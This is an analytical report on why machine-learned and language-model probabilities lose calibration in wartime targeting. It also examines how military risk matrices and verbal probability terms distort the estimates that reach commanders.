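The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. The two were a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur in April 2018. The military first announced that no civilians had died and took a year to correct the record. A Pentagon investigation found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

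In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. It has acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign* (DeCamp, 2026). Unless the Pentagon's annual report includes casualty figures for those strikes, outside monitors will have no official count to compare with their own.

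## Why machine-learned probabilities lose calibration in war

Maven's early software was reportedly less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain. If it had given each detection there a probability of about 30%, analysts would at least have known to check the detections. A detector that is right 30% of the time but gives probabilities of 90% is much more dangerous. Machine-learned probabilities often become too high when conditions change, because a model's accuracy can fall much faster than its confidence.

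### How a trained model produces a probability

Suppose engineers train a neural network to sort vehicles in overhead images into missile launchers, fuel trucks and buses. For each image, the network computes a score z for every category. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of category k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

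Scores of 3 for launcher, 1 for fuel truck and 0 for bus become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The formula does not tie the 84% to how often such images really show launchers. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the correct category of each training image. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that once a large network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. The softmax also divides 100% among only the categories the network was trained on, so the network will label an ambulance or an inflatable decoy as a launcher, a fuel truck or a bus, possibly with high confidence.

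### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, analysts group predictions by stated confidence and calculate the share of each group that was correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the group's average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

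ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The table applies them to the four ways of forecasting 100 missions from the discussion of calibration and discrimination.

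| Stated chance of success | Missions that succeed | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% for one half, 65% for the other | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The forecaster who gives every mission 60% gets a perfect ECE despite having no discrimination. The Brier score also depends on discrimination, so the overconfident forecaster in the bottom row scores better than the one who always answers 60%.

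The Brier score barely responds to errors about rare events, which matters for civilian harm. If one strike in 100 hits a school, a model that always puts the risk at zero scores 0.0100, and a model that correctly puts it at 1% scores 0.0099. A supplier could therefore report an excellent Brier score for software that never warns that a strike may hit a school.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

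The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the scores for the launcher image become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the categories stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of images with known answers.

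Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well. For one network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. But they assumed that the images used to choose the temperature came from the same distribution as the images the network would see later.

Two years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. They distorted photographs in 80 ways, including blur at several strengths. Temperature scaling worked for slight distortions, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best.

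Newer models have not solved the problem, at least for images taken from above. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five levels of cloud, where almost every model became overconfident. For models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the ECE rose from about 3 percentage points to 40, and it was still 40 after temperature scaling. These models were more overconfident under cloud than models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

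Other recent work is more encouraging. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer families of image models were underconfident on familiar photographs. Distortion raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly canceled the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, and at the most severe level of distortion, one model was worse calibrated with scaling than without it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new medical scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar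 data.

So a model will not necessarily become overconfident in war. The results on overhead images are the closest to military targeting, although Lehmann and colleagues simulated the clouds and retrained only a small final part of each model. The most important finding for a buyer is that good calibration on clear images did not predict good calibration under cloud. The correlation between the models' calibration rankings in the two conditions was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

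### Changed inputs, base rates and meanings

A launcher obscured by cloud or smoke no longer looks like the launchers in the model's training images, although the correct label is the same. Engineers can prepare for this kind of change by collecting images of targets in bad weather, at night and under camouflage nets, provided they think of the right conditions.

A change in the base rate, the share of candidates that are real targets, can make a probability inaccurate even if every image is clear. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles. The table shows what happens when it examines 1,000 vehicles.

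| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

When half of all candidates are launchers, 90% of the detector's alarms are correct, but when only one in ten is a launcher, only 50% are correct. The detector recognizes vehicles equally well in both cases, so "90% of alarms are correct" means little without the base rate in the test.

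This error is easy to correct if someone knows the new base rate. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 9 (90% ÷ 10%). With one launcher in ten vehicles, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9, so the alarm makes them even. In war, however, the staff may not know the base rate because they are still trying to find out how many launchers the enemy has left.

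The relationship between what the sensor records and what is true can also change. In a town at peace, a building that nobody enters or leaves is probably empty. In besieged Raqqa, families hid in the basements of such buildings. A model trained to treat a lack of movement as evidence that no civilians were present would have been wrong there, even though the images resembled its training data. The enemy can cause the same kind of change by moving fighters in ambulances. Better cameras do not help, and multiplying the odds by the old factor gives the wrong answer because the factor has changed.

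### Why war is a hard case

An enemy, unlike cloud cover, adapts to a detector's weaknesses by repeating whatever worked. If launchers under netting survive and launchers in the open do not, the enemy will soon put more of them under netting. Decoys harm calibration more than hiding places do because they add false targets designed to receive a high score. As a result, the alarms with the highest confidence may become the least reliable.

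A week of strikes can change the mix of vehicles the detector sees, even if the enemy doesn't adapt. Suppose half of all candidate vehicles are launchers at the start, and the strikes destroy eight launchers in nine while sparing the other vehicles, so that only one candidate in ten is then a launcher. The share of correct alarms falls from 90% to 50%, as in the table, because strikes guided by the detector have removed most of the launchers. A commander who judges the software by its first-week results will therefore trust its alarms too much the following week.

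Commanders also learn the outcomes late, and mostly for the targets they struck. Suppose a model gives each of 100 vehicles an 80% chance of being a launcher, but only 70 are. Analysts review the images and reject 20 vehicles, 15 of which are not launchers. The unit strikes the other 80, of which 65, or 81%, are launchers. The record seems to confirm the model's 80%, but the analysts' review produced that result. If the unit then drops the review to save time, the success rate falls to 70%. The record also omits vehicles that the model rated too low for anyone to consider.

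Data on major wars are scarce. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a well-known set of 3,671 radar images for target recognition. ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, has 1.3 million for training alone. Radar can image targets through cloud, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that labeling the images is expensive. An army can photograph its own vehicles on a test range, but it can't collect images of how an enemy will hide vehicles in a future war.

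Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that novelty defines war, and that an AI system facing an unprecedented tactic or political collapse could fail suddenly rather than gradually. In an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack forgot to consider Taiwan, and the language model they used did not suggest it. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and the model, GPT-4o, is now old. Their argument about missing data is stronger than the exercise. It also applies to human officers, who have no experience of the next war either, though an officer may at least recognize that a situation is new to them.

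### Remedies and their assumptions

Engineers can recalibrate a model every week by choosing a new temperature from the latest confirmed cases. This works if next week's cases resemble last week's and if someone has established what the targets really were. Without confirmed outcomes, engineers must estimate the model's accuracy in the new setting from data collected in the old one. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that such estimates are too optimistic.

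**Conformal prediction** gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Engineers run the model on, say, 99 images with known answers. For each image, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct category from 1 to get an error score. They take the 90th smallest score as the limit. If the limit is 0.8, the set for a new image includes every category with a probability of at least 20%. An image rated 65% launcher, 25% fuel truck and 10% bus gets the set "launcher or fuel truck", so the commander can see that the vehicle may be civilian.

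The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but only if the new images are exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any image could equally well have been in either group. An enemy who changes tactics breaks this condition. The 90% is also an average over all images. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks and 100 are launchers, the sets could contain the true answer for 95% of the trucks and only 45% of the launchers and still average 90%.

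Adaptive versions widen the sets after mistakes. Let α be the error rate the method currently aims for, starting at 0.10. After each prediction, the software updates it:

new α = α + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

Each time a prediction set leaves out the true answer, α falls by 0.045, which makes the next sets wider. Each correct set raises α by 0.005. Over a long run, the error rate returns to about 10% even if the enemy keeps changing. But the software has to receive the true answer soon after each prediction, and the errors may be concentrated in the first days after a change. If investigators check only the targets that were hit, the long-run guarantee doesn't cover the other targets.

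Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, helps when the models make different mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration under real shifts too. Ensembles helped only partly in the tests on satellite images, where one reduced the error at the third level of cloud but increased it at the fifth. The models in those ensembles shared the same pretrained network and differed only in the final part, so they probably made similar mistakes. Models that have never seen a decoy may likewise all mistake one for a real target.

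**Warnings on unfamiliar inputs.** Software can pass its least confident predictions to a human, but Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside the bottom 10% no longer improved accuracy when inputs differed severely from the training data, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. They think it more promising to measure how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training images. This method depends on dangerous cases looking unfamiliar. A smoke-covered launcher may trigger a warning, but a quiet building with families in the basement won't, and enemies build decoys to look as familiar as possible.

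Without confirmed outcomes, nobody can tell whether any of these methods is working. The warnings depend on them least, because the software can compare new images with old ones before anyone knows what the new ones show.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its software mistakes a school for a military building less than 1% of the time, and offers a test in which it made no such mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

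(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A test with ten schools and no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (for so few trials, the exact formula gives slightly less than 3 ÷ 10). Supporting the 1% claim requires about 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires about 475 trials.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use, so 300 images of the same ten schools do not count as 300 trials. After a major software update or a change in enemy tactics, the old trials no longer fully count. An army might need months to collect 300 confirmed cases in one kind of terrain, and the enemy may have changed tactics by then.

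Checking a stated chance of mission success also requires many missions. Measuring a true rate of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250.

### Probabilities from language models

An officer can also ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, how likely a plan is to succeed. The model answers with a probability, but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. According to the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), such a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

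In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but 79% were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. Subtracting nine percentage points from every stated probability would therefore leave the models overconfident on hard questions and make them more underconfident on easy ones.

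One of the six sets was a forecasting test. The models predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the chance that the prediction would fall within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues compared the answers with US life tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance on average, and the true chance was 9.6%. Across all the life-span questions, models designed to reason before answering did much better than ordinary chat models:

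| Type of model | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The reasoning models produced an impressive result, but they may well have learned from life tables, which summarize millions of deaths. No such table exists for the chance that an enemy brigade will surrender.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest. An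 officer therefore cannot assume that a recent model gives reliable probabilities.

The wording of the question also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which the prompt had large effects and no method of asking was always best. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the signal greatly reduced the calibration error. Engineers would still need to test whether the signal stays accurate on military questions.

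### Why agreement is not calibration

Since one answer from a language model may be a fluke, a staff might ask the same question 50 times. If the model identifies a building as a command post in 45 of the 50 answers, the 90% agreement measures how consistent the answers are, not the probability that the building is a command post. All 50 answers come from the same model and the same intelligence report, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the report is out of date, asking again will reproduce the error.

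In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree but are wrong, using 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, agreed with itself less often and was about as accurate. Asking models from different companies only partly solves the problem, because Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

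Reasoning can make the problem worse in one respect, by making a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with and without a reasoning step. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% when it reasoned first, and the chance rose in all ten comparisons in the paper. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so taking the majority answer remained useful. A staff that wants the best single answer has good reason to run a reasoning model several times, but should not report the share of matching answers as a probability.

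Agreement can still serve as a raw score. A staff could record it for several hundred questions with known answers, then replace each level of agreement with the share of answers at that level that were right. For gpt-4.1 on Ding's science questions, agreement of 80% or more would become a probability of 52%. That figure would apply to similar questions, and nobody has established what it would be for command posts.

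## How risk matrices compress estimates into categories

The US military often converts estimates into categories before anyone decides whether to accept a risk. It usually does this with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of probability category and severity category. The Army uses one matrix for operations, and the Pentagon uses another for the hazards of the equipment it buys. A commander who relies on planning software depends on both.

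### The Army's matrix

The Army's matrix comes from the Department of the Army's manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021). Staff judge how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then look up the risk level in the matrix.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
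| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Death, complete mission failure and "unacceptable collateral damage" all count as catastrophic, so one death and fifty deaths fall in the same row. The commander decides whether a given amount of civilian harm is acceptable, but the staff must already have an answer before they can choose the row.

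The Army gives numbers for only two of the five probability categories. A hazard is "frequent" if it will cause harm given about 500 exposures without proper controls, and "likely" if it will do so given about 1,000. These figures may work for heat injuries or helicopters hitting wires, two of the manual's examples, but they work badly for mission failure. The strike on the radar has a 20% chance of failing, a hundred times the one-in-500 rate, so its risk is rated extremely high. A plan with a 99% chance of success would get the same rating, because it would fail five times in 500.

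Staff use the matrix a second time to rate the residual risk. Commanders set their own risk tolerance and publish a policy on who may approve each level of risk. The manual does not tie these levels to ranks. A leader who cannot bring a risk within the commander's tolerance must pass the decision up to the next level of command.

### The system safety matrix

The Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), for equipment, including software. Its matrix has numerical bands for both monetary loss and probability, although the probability bands are only an example in an appendix. Programs may define their own if they document them.

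| Probability | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
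| Improbable (under 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Severity also depends on injuries and environmental damage, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic whatever it costs.

A probability band means little without a stated period, such as a flight hour or a service life. Suppose a drone has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing in each flight hour. Per flight hour, a crash is "remote". Over a service life of 2,000 hours, the chance of a crash is about 18%, which is "frequent". If a crash could kill someone, switching from flight hours to service life raises the risk from serious to high.

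The risk level determines who must sign off. Under the long-standing rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.02* (2008), the top acquisition official of the military service accepts high risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree to any serious or high risk.

The officials' titles are changing. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) describes how the Pentagon is reorganizing program executive offices under "portfolio acquisition executives". The Air Force gave its program executive officers the new title on July 4, 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026). Responsibility for signing off on serious risks presumably passes to the new executives.

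### Two acceptances

An acquisition official accepts the hazards of planning software before the military exposes anyone to them. A different person, the commander, accepts the risk of an operation that relies on the software, perhaps years later.

The acquisition official can't use the ordinary matrix for software because, as the Department of Defense concedes, the chance of a software function failing is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a program would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to call a fault "remote", and about three million to call it "improbable".

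Instead, engineers rate how much control the software has and how severe the harm could be, and the two ratings together determine how much checking the software needs. If software acts on its own and an error could kill someone, engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only supplies information for an operator's decision, they can skip the analysis of the design and code. Software that proposes strikes could fall into this lighter category because a human approves them. That is reasonable only if the human would catch its errors, but players in the mosaic wargames mostly accepted the proposals from the stand-in for the control system.

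A program can also leave the required checks unfinished if someone formally accepts the resulting risk. For advisory software whose errors could kill, this counts as a medium risk, so the program manager can accept it without the users' agreement. A commander could then receive an estimate of an "80% chance of success" from software with unfinished checks, without having had any say in accepting that risk. The program manager who accepted it could not have known which enemy the software would be used against.

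If experience after a system is fielded shows that a hazard is worse than officials thought, someone must accept the revised risk. This rule works well for failing brakes but is much harder to apply to an overconfident estimate, because a failed strike that the software gave an 80% chance of success looks like bad luck and may never be reported as a fault.

### Why matrices misrank risks

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is mathematical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared matrix ratings with a simple measure of risk, probability multiplied by loss.

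In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same risk level because a matrix has only a few. Even when two hazards get different levels, the ranges of risk those levels cover often overlap. In the Pentagon's matrix, the cell for remote probability and critical severity covers expected losses from $1 (a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million) to almost $10,000 (a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million).

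Overlap can also lead a matrix to rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cells are rectangles, but hazards with equal expected losses lie along a curve, which passes through cells with different ratings. The following two hazards are invented, but their ratings follow from the Pentagon's example bands.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.000002 (remote) | 0.0009 (remote) |
| Loss | $12 million (catastrophic) | $9 million (critical) |
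| Expected loss | $24 | $8,100 |
| Risk level | Serious | Medium |

Hazard B has more than 300 times the expected loss of Hazard A, but accepting A requires a more senior signature. B is 450 times as likely as A, but both fall in the "remote" band, which covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. Their losses differ much less but fall in different severity categories because they lie on either side of $10 million.

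Disasters often deserve more weight than their expected loss suggests, especially when a loss would end a campaign. But that would justify the ranking here only if losing $12 million were more than 450 times as bad as losing $9 million.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when probability and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when the likelier hazards tend to be milder. Take a two-by-two matrix with probability and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard below the line on both scales is rated low, and a hazard above it on one scale is rated medium. Suppose every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has a risk of only 0.035 but is rated medium.

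Every hazard rated medium in this example is smaller than every hazard rated low, so a commander would do better to compare them by tossing a coin than by using the matrix. This is because the product of likelihood and severity is largest here when both are moderate, whereas the matrix gives a higher rating when one of them is extreme. Real matrices have more cells and real hazards don't lie on a perfect line, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, likelihood and severity may well be negatively correlated among military hazards, since commanders try hardest to remove the hazards that are both likely and severe.

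Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* and added that rankings can depend on arbitrary scales. Some organizations score probability and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiply the scores. If one hazard scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity, and another scores 3 and 2, the products are 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If the organization numbers the same categories in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the worst score, the products become 5 and 12. A lower product now means a greater risk, so the first hazard ranks as worse.

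The two military matrices avoid this problem because users look up the risk level instead of multiplying scores, but their category boundaries are still arbitrary. When the Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882E in 2012, it raised the dollar values that define severity, so some hazards could have dropped a category even though they would cost just as much as before.

### What a cell leaves out

When staff put a probability computed by planning software into a matrix cell, the cell doesn't show how uncertain the number is. Suppose a model puts the chance of a $5 million loss at 0.5%, but its past errors suggest that the true chance could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. Under the Pentagon's bands, the risk is serious at the central estimate, medium at the low end of the range and high at the high end. A different official has the authority to accept each level, so uncertainty about the model also makes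 it uncertain who should decide. A second model with the same estimate but a range of 0.4% to 0.6% would put the risk in the same cell.

Small risks also add up. Suppose a staff planning 100 missions finds that each has a 1% chance of losing an aircraft, which they classify as critical severity. If they call 1% "unlikely", as many people would in ordinary speech, each mission is low risk on the Army's matrix. (By the manual's own figure for "frequent", 1% would make the risk extremely high, so the rating depends on how the staff interpret the probability terms.) If the missions are independent, the chance of losing at least one aircraft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred officers could each correctly accept the risk of one mission without anyone asking their common superior to approve the combined risk.

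The total also depends on whether the risks share a cause. If they are independent, the 100 missions lose one aircraft on average, and there is about a 2% chance of losing four or more. Suppose instead that the whole 1% risk comes from a single software flaw that, if it exists, would cause the loss of the aircraft on every mission. The average is still one aircraft and each mission still goes into the same cell, but there is now a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100.

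The Department of the Army recognizes part of this problem in its manual, which notes that repeating an activity increases the risk and that several low risks may together make a mission medium risk. But the manual gives no method for calculating the combined risk and leaves it to the commander's judgment. That may be adequate for five hazards in one road march, but a commander is unlikely to arrive at the figure of 63% by judgment, and cannot use it to detect a shared software flaw that no individual worksheet mentions.

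### The case for matrices, and the alternatives

A platoon leader can use a risk matrix in a few minutes without data or a computer. Filling it in makes people name hazards they might otherwise have ignored and discuss what to do about them. Shared risk levels also let an organization set in advance which decisions must go to someone more senior, which matters when a subordinate is under pressure to accept a risk. The Army warns, however, that the risk level is not an absolute measure of danger and that experience counts for more than the codes.

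These advantages depend on people using the process properly. A U.S. Army article on how units manage risk concludes that the process is not working well, and suggests that a lack of education may be one cause. The advantages are also greatest when nobody has numbers. When planning software has already computed a probability, converting it into a word saves little time and throws away information. A better argument for using a word is that a bare "80%" may look more precise than it is, though a staff that knows how uncertain the figure is could report a range instead.

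The simplest fix is to use finer bands. If a program split "remote" into three tenfold bands, Hazard A would fall in the lowest and Hazard B in the highest, and the program could then assign B the higher risk level. MIL-STD-882E allows programs to change the matrix with formal approval. Finer bands would still leave out the uncertainty range and the total across missions.

Reporting the numbers would keep more information. For the radar strike, the report could give the chance of success with a range, the expected losses, and the chance of losing more than, say, four aircraft. Rules on who decides could use such figures directly, for example by requiring a general to decide on any strike with more than two expected civilian deaths. This would preserve the matrix's most useful function, but the figures would need to be calibrated.

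A senior commander could control accumulated risk by setting a limit on expected losses for a whole campaign and subtracting each approved mission's expected loss from it. The 100 missions would use up one expected aircraft loss. A running total does not show whether the risks share a cause, so analysts would also have to simulate the missions together. Subordinates might treat the limit as permission to take risks up to that amount.

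Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel recommend replacing matrices with decision analysis, in which analysts list the options, estimate the probability of each outcome and state how good or bad it would be. This is the most complete of these alternatives and the only one that can show whether another reconnaissance flight is worth the delay. It is also the slowest, and it requires commanders to say openly how many drones they would give up to protect one pilot. For a strike in the next ten minutes, a staff can probably manage no more than a probability with a range and a rule about who decides.

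Recent revisions to MIL-STD-882E do not address Cox's criticisms. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the addition of civilian harm to the dangers that engineers should consider, but no change to the matrix. The Pentagon group responsible for the standard had also considered replacing it with an industry one. It rejected the candidate partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix, which suggests that the members saw the matrix as a strength.

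The group later identified 62 gaps in the standard, and DeLuca (2024) described a possible revision F, with a revision G to follow. Neither has replaced Change 1. The reorganization of 2025 and 2026 changes which officials sign for a risk but not how anyone rates it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 90-802*, a risk management instruction dated January 2026, still includes a sample matrix.

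## How probabilities are communicated to commanders

Officers and intelligence analysts reduce estimates to broad categories in prose as well as in risk matrices. When they call an outcome "likely" or "possible", the reader has to guess what number, if any, they had in mind.

### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility" that year. As Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who served on the board that approved the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

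Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meaning of words that express probability. They began with 11 phrases but settled on five because they decided the evidence in intelligence work was too weak for finer distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible", without any adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

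The table never became official in Kent's time. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word, and Kent conceded this. Synonyms kept multiplying, partly because nobody would tell the head of the CIA that he couldn't use a phrase he had just written. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

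### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their report, which the State Department has published as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, said the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

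About 1,500 exiles landed in April. Within days, 140 were dead and the Cuban army had captured nearly 1,200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*. Kennedy complained that all the military experts and the CIA had assured him the plan would succeed.

Writing "30%" would have prevented that misunderstanding, but it might not have prevented the invasion. The memorandum already contained serious warnings. The chiefs thought the landing would probably go well, but they wrote that ultimate success required a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They also admitted they had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had no evidence that Cubans in significant numbers would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House into thinking success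 was still likely (summarized in National Security Archive, 2026).

The plan also changed after the chiefs assessed it. They had examined a landing beside a small city, where hills would help the defense. Kennedy then asked for a more remote site, and the CIA chose a narrow inlet with swamps on both sides. Even a clearly stated estimate of 30% would have applied to the earlier plan. A commander who moves a strike by six hours or swaps one drone for another likewise needs a new estimate.

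### The current scale, and why confidence is separate

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
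| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The radar strike's 80% chance of success falls on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", so an analyst could use either term. A commander who requires at least a 70% chance can't tell from the word "likely" whether a plan qualifies. The meanings of the terms have also changed since Kent, who would have called an 85% chance "probable".

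Directive 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, which includes the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the subject. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may confuse the two.

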